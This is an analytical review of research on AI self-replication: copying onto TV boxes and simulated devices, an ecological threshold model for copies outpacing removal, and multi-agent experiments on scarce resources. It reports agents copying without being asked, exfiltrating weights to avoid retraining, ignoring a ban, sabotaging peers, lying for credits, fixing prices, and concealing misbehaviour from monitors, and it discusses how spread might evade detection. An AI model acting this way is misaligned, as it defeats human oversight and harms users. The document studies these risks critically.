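Household devices far outnumber servers with powerful processors, and many of these devices are poorly secured. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic that tested whether small models could spread through household devices.

Anthropic's researchers bought 15 Android TV boxes for about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, an open Google model with 26 billion weights, so the researchers split the model across all 15. It ran, but at less than half a token per second, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. At that speed it would write fewer than 43,200 tokens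 a day.

In another experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and started an agent on one of them. They told it to find the other machines, copy itself and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

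Together, the two experiments do not show AI spreading through real household devices. Gemma ran on real TV boxes but did not spread. GLM-5.2 did spread, but the devices were simulated and easy to enter.

When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came entirely from information that copies learned and passed on. This shows useful inheritance but not selection, because the experiment did not depend on copies with better notes outcompeting copies with worse ones. Selection could act on such notes if different branches of a lineage kept different versions.

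Zhou and Freeman expect any spread through household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Stanciuc compares the possible extent of such spread with Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap Android TV boxes. If each instance needed 15 boxes, two million boxes could hold about 133,000 instances. A population that started from one instance and doubled every three days would reach that limit in about seven weeks.

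Those 133,000 instances would have very little computing power. Stanciuc reports that a network the size of Kimwolf would equal about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre processor. Renting that much hardware would cost roughly $100 to $160 an hour at the prices Air and colleagues give. A population on household devices would therefore compete weakly for most paid work, but it would be hard to eliminate because it would have no central off switch. It could also do harm that takes little computation, such as flooding websites with traffic.

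### Weak targets and large files

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, called Anthropic's test "engineered to succeed". He pointed out, Nolan reports, that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password. This is a good reason not to treat GLM-5.2's four successes in five trials as a forecast. It does less to weaken Anthropic's narrower claim that models are learning to do the steps after entry, because the researchers made entry easy to study those steps.

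Palisade's targets were also weak. Each server had one simple security flaw and none of the usual defences, such as software that detects intruders. The servers stored the login details that an agent needed to take over the machine, which real web applications rarely do. Air and colleagues acknowledge all of this and regard the copying after the break-in as their main contribution.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence describes Palisade's experiment as a series of fairly standard break-in techniques. He thinks a leading model such as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly spread this way because it needs too much hardware. Even Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes. A gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in 16 minutes, but a home connection uploading at 20 megabits per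 second would need about 13 hours.

Experts also told Live Science that such large transfers would look suspicious on a company network. Air and colleagues answer that companies working with AI routinely move large models between servers, so one more transfer might go unnoticed. Household devices such as TV boxes don't normally send gigabytes of data to devices in other homes, so internet providers could detect these transfers and disconnect customers with infected devices. A self-copying system would therefore have few suitable machines on the networks where its traffic would blend in, and copying itself across the more plentiful household devices would be slow and conspicuous.

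Watkins thinks the nearer danger is criminals who use AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues also consider human misuse, and their two main scenarios are deliberate release and a system that copies itself on its own initiative. Who starts the first copy makes little difference to the growth of the population if nobody can stop the later ones. However, someone who releases a self-copying program may choose to keep control of it, and criminals have reasons to avoid a program that spreads conspicuously enough to attract the police.

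### Copying that nobody requested

The researchers at Fudan, Palisade and Anthropic all told their systems to make copies in the main experiments. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) left out that instruction in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, which tested how agents running on 21 models behaved in simulated company data centres. In one task, an agent had to keep a busy online service responding within 50 milliseconds. It could do this by starting more copies of the service, which ran on the agent's own model. Each model had ten trials.

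Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B solved the problem every time. Claude created 20 copies over the ten trials, exactly as many as it needed, while Qwen created 66 and exceeded the required number in every trial. GPT-4o exceeded the required number in only one trial but created 38 copies overall, so that trial must have produced about 20. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the models had a marked tendency towards uncontrolled copying under such pressures.

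This is evidence of waste more than of a drive to spread. The agents had permission to manage the service, the copies stayed inside the data centre, and an agent unsure whether two copies were enough might start ten to be safe. An owner paying for the extra hardware would soon notice. If owners didn't check, wasteful copying could still affect which models become common, because an unneeded copy uses as much compute as a useful one.

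Zhang and colleagues then forbade the agents to use the data centre's resources, a ban that conflicted with the goal of keeping the service fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making copies and left the service overloaded. Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made more copies than it needed in the first test, ignored the ban and made the same 20 copies as before. When the instructions instead included a threat of shutdown, none of the four models in this comparison copied more than in the original task, although Zhang and colleagues warn that threats to an agent's survival may trigger aggressive copying.

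Other evidence suggests that particular situations can lead current models to copy themselves without being asked, but there is little sign that they generally try to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

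### When copies outpace losses

Even a system that often succeeds in copying itself will die out if people remove the copies faster than it makes them. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe this balance with a simple equation. Time passes in periods that are each long enough for one attempt. In each period, every agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a success adds an average of *κ* new agents. A fraction *μ* of existing agents disappears, for example because someone shuts them down or they run out of compute. The expected change in a population of *N* agents over one period is then

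N · (κp − μ)

The population grows only if

p > μ / κ

Suppose 30% of agents disappear in each period and each success adds two agents. The success rate required to keep the population steady is 0.3/2, or 15%. If agents succeed 5% of the time, a population of 100 gains 10 and loses 30, leaving 80. If they succeed 20% of the time, it gains 40 and loses 30, reaching 110. Whether the population grows or shrinks doesn't depend on its size, because gains and losses are both proportional to it.

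The laboratory success rates say little on their own about whether copies would multiply, because the formula also depends on how often a system tries to copy itself and how quickly copies are lost. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If half of all copies disappeared every ten days, losses would be about 0.3% an hour. A system that made one attempt an hour and gained one copy per success could grow by succeeding once in 350 attempts. If each attempt took a day, as it might on household devices, it would need to succeed about once in 15.

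Palisade's success rates are far above one in 350, but its agents started every attempt with the address of a vulnerable server. Outside the laboratory, most attempts might fail because the agent could not find such a server. Copies running on expensive processors might also attract attention much sooner than an ordinary intruder. The supply of suitable machines and how quickly copies are removed are therefore likely to matter more than whether a model completes 19% or 33% of runs against an easy target.

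### A population threshold

In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen reported that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when members of a population do better as the population gets larger. In the strong form, the population dies out below a certain size and grows above it. Crawley and Tanaka argue that AI agents could show the same pattern if they shared discoveries and divided up the work, as agents did in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026.

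In their collaborative model, all the agents make one joint attempt in each period. They treat the attempt as a search through many possible sequences of actions. Each further step of the search solves a constant fraction of the remaining failures, but it also multiplies the amount of work. More agents can do more work, so the chance of success rises with their number, though more and more slowly:

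p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) · N⁻ᵝ

Here *p₁* is the success rate of a single agent, and *β* measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population at which gains match losses:

threshold = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

If one agent succeeds 5% of the time and *β* is 0.02, doubling the number of agents cuts the failure rate by only about 1.4%, for example from 95% to 93.7%. With the same losses and gains as before, the threshold is (0.95/0.85)⁵⁰, or about 260 agents.

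| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected change per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −20% |
| 16 | 10.1% | −10% |
| 100 | 13.4% | −3% |
| 260 | 15.0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 17.3% | +5% |
| 10,000 | 21.0% | +12% |

A developer who tested 16 of these agents would see their number clearly shrink, although a population of 1,000 would be expected to grow. Crawley and Tanaka therefore argue that tests on small groups cannot establish that a large group is safe. They propose population pacing, which means increasing the number of agents gradually while measuring their abilities.

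The threshold is extremely sensitive to the numbers that go into it:

| Change to the example | Threshold |
|---|---|
| No change | 260 agents |
| One agent succeeds 10% of the time | 17 agents |
| 40% of agents disappear in each period | 5,400 agents |
| Collaboration helps twice as much (*β* = 0.04) | 16 agents |
| Collaboration helps half as much (*β* = 0.01) | 68,000 agents |

Increasing losses from 30% to 40% raises the threshold about twentyfold, so removing copies somewhat faster can give a large margin of safety. A better model can remove that margin just as easily, so Crawley and Tanaka recommend re-estimating the threshold for each new generation of models.

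### How far to trust the threshold

The model's most important assumption is that a successful joint attempt adds agents in proportion to the size of the group. With two new agents per existing agent, a success by 1,000 agents adds 2,000. This could happen if the agents found a flaw shared by a huge number of machines and each used it separately. But if one success gave access to only ten machines, the gain could not exceed ten agents per period, however many agents had worked on it. Losses of 30% per period would then keep the population below about 34.

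The equation also describes the average outcome, which can differ greatly from the typical one. In the example, a joint attempt either fails, leaving 70% of the population, or succeeds, leaving 270%. At the threshold it succeeds 15% of the time, or three times in 20 periods, and three successes with 17 failures would reduce 260 agents to about 12. The average stays level only because a few lucky populations become enormous. The typical population would hold steady only if the chance of success were about 26%, which would take roughly 350,000 agents. A population could avoid much of this risk by splitting into many separate teams, each larger than 260, so that the successes of some made up for the failures of others.

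Crawley and Tanaka also assume that machines don't become scarce and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Both assumptions favour growth. If 10,000 agents caused enough damage for companies and governments to work together to find them, losses could rise faster than the chance of success, and the population might not start growing at any size.

Agents could also become harder to coordinate as their number grows. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, a developer tests 16 agents that succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate, and the threshold is 463 agents. If work grows more slowly than the number of agents because they duplicate each other's efforts, the threshold rises to 1,714. If large groups obstruct each other so much that additional agents reduce the work done, the population grows only between 761 and 2,610 agents and would then level off near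 the upper figure.

The model leaves out selection, because it keeps the mix of agents fixed as the population grows. If some agents were harder for people to find than others, they would become more common and average losses would fall. This could happen even if every copy were exact, as long as the population began with several different models or sets of notes. Selection could therefore lower the threshold as the population grew, making it harder to push the population back below it.

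### What researchers have measured

The tests supply some of the numbers the model needs, but only under favourable conditions:

| Quantity | Measurements so far | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (*p*) | 0% to 81% against weak servers that researchers had chosen | The rate against defended machines that the agent has to find |
| Copies added per success (*κ*) | Palisade's runs offered one target at a time; Anthropic's simulated network had eight machines | How many suitable machines one success would open up |
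| Losses (*μ*) | None, because nobody tried to remove the copies | How fast owners, internet providers and governments would remove them |
| Time per attempt | 30 to 60 minutes per copy on servers; an estimated day or more on household devices | The time needed to find targets |
| Effect of collaboration (*β*) | Estimates from groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on other tasks | The effect on copying, especially in large groups |

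Crawley and Tanaka estimated *β* from OpenAI's published results for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. For a test of exploiting known software flaws, they obtained values between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning each agent did. Those values would put the threshold in the 260-agent example anywhere from 5 to 86 agents. But each estimate is based on three data points, and many other curves would fit those points equally well while predicting very different results for larger groups. Crawley and Tanaka therefore do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. They point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on one mathematical problem, but has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16.

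## Experiments with AI agents competing for scarce resources

Copies that spread to new machines would eventually meet other AI systems that need the same machines. Crawley and Tanaka's model leaves this out, because all its agents work together. Other researchers have put language-model agents into games and simulated worlds with scarce resources. Most of these agents cannot reproduce, so the experiments show how agents behave when resources run short, but not which agents would become more common as a result.

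### Seven agents and a shared limit

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents choose in each round whether to use a shared resource, such as a charging station or a wireless channel. The resource overloaded if more than *C* agents tried to use it at once. An agent gained a point if it tried when there was room or held back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

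The agents ran on small language models with 124 to 410 million weights, which cars or medical devices could run without an internet connection. Each model saw only how many agents had tried in recent rounds, and predicted the next number. A separate program used the prediction to calculate *q*, the probability that demand would stay within the limit. The agent then tried to use the resource with probability

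p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q)

where *p* is the agent's disposition. If *q* is 0.8, an agent with a *p* of 1 trusts the prediction and tries 80% of the time. An agent with a *p* of 0 bets against the prediction and tries 20% of the time.

Johnson compared five versions of this population at every limit from one to six:

| Version | Different models | Agents learn | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
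| Independent coin flips | No | No | No |
| Identical models that learn | No | Yes | No |
| Different models | Yes | No | No |
| Different models that learn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different models that learn and form groups | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Agents learn by making small changes to *p*. In the last version, they also join agents with similar dispositions and leave groups that perform badly.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the coin-flipping agents caused the fewest overloads and the identical learning agents caused the most. When it could serve more than about 60%, the two most sophisticated versions almost never overloaded it. The crossover came near one half, and Johnson also found it with 11 and 15 agents. On this basis, seven electric cars that share two chargers should run identical cheap software, but with five chargers they should run different models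 that learn.

### Why the crossover is near one half

In the version with groups, the agents usually split into a group of three that followed the predictions, a group of three that bet against them, and one agent on its own. When one group tried to use the resource, the other tended to hold back, so demand was usually three or four agents. That much demand overloads a resource that can serve only two agents, but not one that can serve five.

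Groups also limit how far demand can swing, because the variance of demand grows with the square of the number of agents that act together. For seven agents, the sum of the squared group sizes is 7² = 49 if all move together, but 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if they split into groups of three, three and one. In runs with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when the resource could serve six agents. When it could serve ten, groups increased overloads by 8.9 points, because agents without groups spread their demand more evenly.

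The position of the crossover depends partly on the agents' starting dispositions, which Johnson spaced evenly from 0 to 1, so that they averaged one half. If all the models make similar predictions, the formula then gives an average chance of trying of about one half, whatever those predictions are. A population that started with mostly cautious or mostly eager agents might have a different crossover.

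The comparison with coin flips also favours the simplest agents under scarcity. Each coin came up "try" with probability *C*/7, so it depended on both the limit and the number of agents, which the other agents did not know. When capacity was plentiful, the sophisticated agents avoided overloads partly by leaving some of it idle. With room for five, coin flips would lead five agents to try on average and cause an overload in 36% of rounds. Groups of three or four rarely cause an overload, but they leave one or two places empty.

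Johnson reports that some agents did very well while the system failed. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents that followed the predictions won 84.2% of rounds in the version with groups, although the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Since only 8.5% of rounds had no overload, at least about 90% of those wins came from holding back during an overload, which avoided a penalty but did not give the winners control of the resource.

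The experiment is also weak evidence about factions, because Johnson's program sorted agents by disposition and so could not test whether they would favour relatives. One model from the OPT family joined two models from the Pythia family instead of its own relative, but this doesn't show that shared ancestry matters little. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the program.

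### Larger models and agents that can talk

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested larger commercial models in a similar game, but told the agents the limit and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, the larger of these models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 did so in 53.8%, and agents choosing by coin flip would have done so in 31.25%.

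This doesn't establish that greater ability caused the extra overloads. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personality prompts and the amount of added randomness may also have differed between the two sets of runs. Prompts alone had a large effect. In games with three agents and room for one, the share of rounds that were overloaded ranged from 25% when every prompt described a cautious agent to 89% when every prompt described an optimist. The four-agent games had room for exactly half the players, so they cannot show whether larger models do better when resources are plentiful.

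The paper's 72.5% overload rate is hard to reconcile with another of its results. Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent games with large models into a category whose members contributed to an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. An overload in these games takes at least three of the four agents, so if the 72.5% comes from the same games, the average agent must have contributed in at least 54% of rounds.

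The paper's "tribes" are categories from a statistical procedure that sorted agents by behaviour, such as how often they requested the resource. The agents could not communicate and did not know who else was playing, so they could not organise a faction.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 agents decided whether to visit a bar that is unpleasant when crowded. Mori and Johnson report that the agents formed groups by talking to each other, and that attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity. This is better evidence that groups can arise without being programmed, although forming a social group is much less than taking control of a resource.

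### Resources that agents can use up

Some resources recover only if their users leave enough behind. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. The agents can take 10 tons each per month forever. If they take 12 tons each, the lake holds 80 tons the next month and 40 the month after, when they empty it.

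*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Piatti and colleagues tested whether agents running on 15 models could share a common resource in three scenarios. The agents' societies collapsed in 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario. Much better models are now available, so this failure rate is weak evidence about today's agents.

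Newer agents can still overwhelm a shared system. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested access 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Copies of one model may be especially prone to this because they tend to make the same choice at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their part of a project the same name. Matching names do little harm, but when all the copies request more of a scarce resource, it runs short immediately. Johnson's identical learning agents did badly for a similar reason.

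### Copies with conflicting orders

Anthropic also tested what happens when copies cannot all succeed. It gave three instances of the same Claude model control of a shared codebase and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

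All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's accounts and disguised their own code as someone else's. Some of the sabotage code could copy itself. The agents were not told to do any of this, but their instructions gave them incompatible goals and no rule for settling disputes.

Outcomes differed greatly between model generations. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. With Claude Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% ended in a truce. In many successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a human to decide.

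Ability alone does not explain the change. Anthropic notes that its most capable models often locked the others out before making peace, and could lock them out faster than weaker models could. In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute with a performance contest between the languages. One agent proposed measures that looked neutral but would probably favour its own language, and the losers accepted the result. This ended the sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves which users would get what they had asked for.

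The three instances had identical weights but did not act as one group, because their instructions gave them different aims. The winner was not copied and its methods were not passed on to later agents, so the experiment involved conflict but no selection between variants. Newer models reached truces far more often, which suggests that developers can change how agents handle conflict.

### A town where agents turned to crime

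*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The agents could talk, vote, write, work on projects, steal, punch each other and burn down buildings. They steadily lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents could earn by persuading the others to vote them a grant. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but nobody enforced them.

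Akkil and colleagues ran one town on each of four models and a fifth on a mixture. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account, gives the number of crimes in a representative run of each:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 |

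The paper's own count for the mixed town is lower, at 237, and covers punches, thefts and arson. Akkil and colleagues say the general pattern was the same when they repeated the runs.

Crime does not seem to have determined which agents survived. Every Gemini agent survived in the town with the most crime, and every GPT-5-mini agent died in a town with almost none. Hyland-Wood and colleagues examined the original records and concluded that the agents appeared to have died because they ran out of energy. Some still had credits to recharge when they died, which looks more like poor self-maintenance than losing a competition for resources to stronger agents.

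The town without crime still had dishonest competition for credits. Claude agents told others that they had no credits and would shut down without help, although records showed that they had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases, more than in any other town. Agents can therefore obey every formal rule and still try to take resources from each other by deception.

### How much the prompts invited

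The Grok agents' instructions offer a simpler partial explanation for their 183 crimes than the one the makers gave. Every agent needed influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to get it, though it also said that violence was a crime. The profile of one agent, Anchor, told it to "manufacture productive conflict" and suggested "physical confrontations". Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but the Grok agents committed their crimes in about four days.

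Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model and ran it many times for two or three simulated days each. Anchor committed 90% of the crimes in one study and 86% in another. After other agents reported an offender and the system punished it, the median time until its next crime was one simulated hour. The researchers had increased the rewards for crime in these two studies until it was common enough to study, so the totals do not show whether the newer model was more violent than the old one.

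The prompt cannot be the whole explanation. Anchor had the same profile in the original Claude town, where nobody committed a crime. In the mixed town, where Anchor ran on Gemini, it committed three crimes, while two other Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237. The model and the profile both seem to matter, and so does chance, because the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 33 in three of the rebuilt towns with identical rules and no added rewards for crime.

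Emergence AI also argues that safe agents can learn bad behaviour from their neighbours, because Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions in the mixed town. Grok agents' behaviour improved by a larger amount, with crimes falling from 4.6% of their actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. But a Gemini agent had Anchor's profile in the mixed town, so the remaining Grok agents may instead have had less aggressive instructions.

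An agent can commit many crimes without becoming dominant. Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that crime in the original town gave the offender nothing of value, and Anchor never took over the rebuilt town.

The original agents could vote to add a new agent, which the town's administrator could create if 70% of the voters approved. The mixed town approved one after most of its members had died, but the new agent never appeared. No town produced any offspring, so selection could not take place.

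### Agents that could reproduce

Agents reproduced in a 2025 experiment modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, replaced the simple agents with language models. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reaching food added 50. An agent could use 150 units to create another, and it died when its energy ran out. The agents were not told to survive or reproduce, but their instructions described how much energy reproduction required and what happened at zero energy.

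With plenty of food and no option to attack, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami used only this cheap model because so many agents became too expensive to run. Their budget therefore limited the population before the simulated food supply did. In longer runs with other models, they capped the population at 60.

They then tested extreme scarcity by placing two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food. An agent could roughly double the time it had left by killing the other.

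| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with an attack after calling it a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials with the standard prompt. The prompt in the last column added only one sentence, which told the agent it was a player in a simulation game.

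Masumori and Ikegami interpret the attacks as evidence of genuine survival instincts. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The standard prompt stated that agents could "attack and kill" others for energy. Milder wording gave similar results in preliminary tests, but the prompt still presented the action together with its reward.

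The results do not show that models simply become more aggressive as they get newer or larger. GPT-4.1 came out after GPT-4o and never attacked in this test. In another test, agents were told to collect treasure, which required crossing a lethal area. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did. If the danger is that agents will abandon a task to survive, these larger models did better than GPT-4o.

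The paper describes no inherited differences between the agents. Offspring had the same kind of prompt as their parents, and nothing suggests that a parent's habits passed to them. The population could grow towards a Malthusian limit, but it could not evolve as Tierra's programs did. To test selection, researchers could start with several models in one world and run each offspring on its parent's model. They could then see whether models that attacked or models that shared became more common.

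### Cooperation across generations

Some experiments with language models include inheritance, meaning that strategies that do well carry over into the next generation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite one that used a donor game, in which an agent can give up resources to provide a larger benefit to another agent. Cooperation differed between models, and letting agents spend resources to punish others helped one model's population keep cooperating.

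The donor game is closer to evolutionary competition than any of the town experiments, because a strategy's success affects what later agents inherit. It shows that selection among language-model agents need not eliminate cooperation. But the game includes no people, so it cannot show whether cooperative agents would share resources with humans.

Greater reasoning ability does not reliably make agents more cooperative. In experiments that Hyland-Wood and colleagues review, reasoning models often avoided joining a group that punished selfishness, and benefited from other agents' contributions without making their own. Some non-reasoning models joined and cooperated. Contracts and mediators supported much more cooperation than repeated play or reputation did. In a simulated market with 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than punishing cheats afterwards.

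Agents can also cooperate at people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that cost them all the same amount, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. If a court broke up a company run by copied AI managers, those managers could coordinate prices in the same ways.

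## Selection and unauthorised spread among AI systems in use

The agents in these experiments fought, traded and made peace, but the outcomes did not determine which models people ran afterwards. In ordinary use, some AI models have more running copies and more successors than others. People make nearly all the decisions that lead to these differences, although they don't always foresee the results.

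### How a model gains and loses copies

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so nobody else can start an instance. Customers still influence how many instances run by what they pay for. If a bank moves its customer service from one model to another, the first model needs fewer chips and the second needs more.

Lo and Zhao count distillation as another way for models to replicate. In distillation, developers train a new model on an older model's output, so the new model picks up some of the older one's behaviour without copying its weights. A model can therefore leave descendants after its last instance has stopped.

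The number of instances can change much more abruptly than the replicator equation suggests. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 as the new default and removed GPT-4o. The switch was one company's decision, not the result of GPT-4o gradually losing ground to a faster-growing rival.

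### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, then retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after first removing it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to move their work to other models and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o and used a smaller OpenAI model to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users wrote about relationships and working habits they had built over months, and many doubted that the replacements were adequate. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 6% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Both studies looked at people who were already discussing the change, so neither shows how many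 of ChatGPT's users cared about it.

GPT-4o comes close to the charming, hard-to-delete systems that Hendrycks warned of. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Some people at OpenAI liked the model less, and Wu quotes one staff member's post: "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

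This required no planning by GPT-4o. People use a model more if they enjoy talking to it, and those who enjoy it most have a reason to defend it. But the campaign only delayed the model's retirement, because OpenAI controlled the weights. Wu notes that OpenAI has not offered developers a fixed copy of the later version of GPT-4o. If the weights had been public, the model's admirers could have kept running and modifying it for as long as they had the hardware.

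### Flattery

Users can also reward a trait that the developer doesn't want. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because its answers were too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. If people give higher ratings to flattering answers, training on those ratings makes a model more flattering.

This case shows how users' approval can strengthen an unwanted trait, but not that the trait spread from one model to another. OpenAI removed the update within days, after its flattery became obvious. Milder flattery might have earned good ratings without causing complaints, and developers who trained on similar ratings could then have produced the same trait in unrelated models.

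Developers' attempts to remove a trait can also teach a model to hide it. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, who penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to conceal the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. Even complete control over training, which these researchers had, does not guarantee control over which traits a model keeps.

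### Family trees of open models

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so its lineage can grow without its developer's help. Hugging Face, a website where developers share such models, has the largest collection of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site from their records.

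One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct offspring: 13 compressed versions, which store the weights less precisely, and 5 fine-tuned versions. All 128 later descendants come from two of the fine-tuned versions.

The number of downloads is a poor measure of a model's fitness, because a popular model doesn't necessarily have many offspring. The most downloaded model on the site was an explicit-image detector, while FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most recorded offspring.

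Laufer and colleagues also tested whether related models resemble each other, by comparing the information that developers publish with each model, such as its licence, languages and intended task. Models from the same family were more alike than random pairs, as inheritance would predict. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent usually resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random, the two siblings would resemble each other less, because each would differ from the parent by one set of changes and from its sibling by two. The changes must therefore tend to go in the same direction.

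Licences changed in about 15% of 320,065 recorded cases of inheritance between models, and about 84% of those changes fit a single order that runs broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones. Some of the changes may have broken the terms of the original licence. Models also moved from supporting many languages towards supporting only English, and their documentation was on average about half as long as their parents'.

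These are features of the models' descriptions, not their weights. Developers who use the same fine-tuning tool often get the same automatically generated text, which could make siblings look alike even if they behave differently. The study shows that open models form large lineages, but it doesn't measure whether traits such as honesty pass from parent to offspring.

### When a common trait gives no advantage

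A trait can become common in a lineage without any selection. Suppose that all models have the same number of offspring. When someone modifies a model with a restrictive licence, there is a 10% chance that the new version gets a permissive one. The chance of a change in the other direction is 2%. The share of models with permissive licences will then approach

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02) = 83%

even though the licence gave none of them an advantage. To show that selection was responsible, researchers would have to find that models with permissive licences left more offspring. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure from the market explains the trends, but they mainly measured how traits changed between parents and offspring. Their results fit either explanation.

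A trait may also be common because the founder of a lineage had it. Biologists call this a founder effect, as when most people on an island share a rare gene because one of the first settlers carried it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) applies the idea to language models that can handle images as well as text, using 3.02 million recorded links between parent models and the models derived from them. If thousands of developers start from the same model because it was free and appeared early, its flaws can become common even if they help nobody.

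The ten largest model families on Hugging Face grew slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Developers' interest probably limited this growth, since storing another file is cheap and newer models keep appearing.

### Agents made of text files

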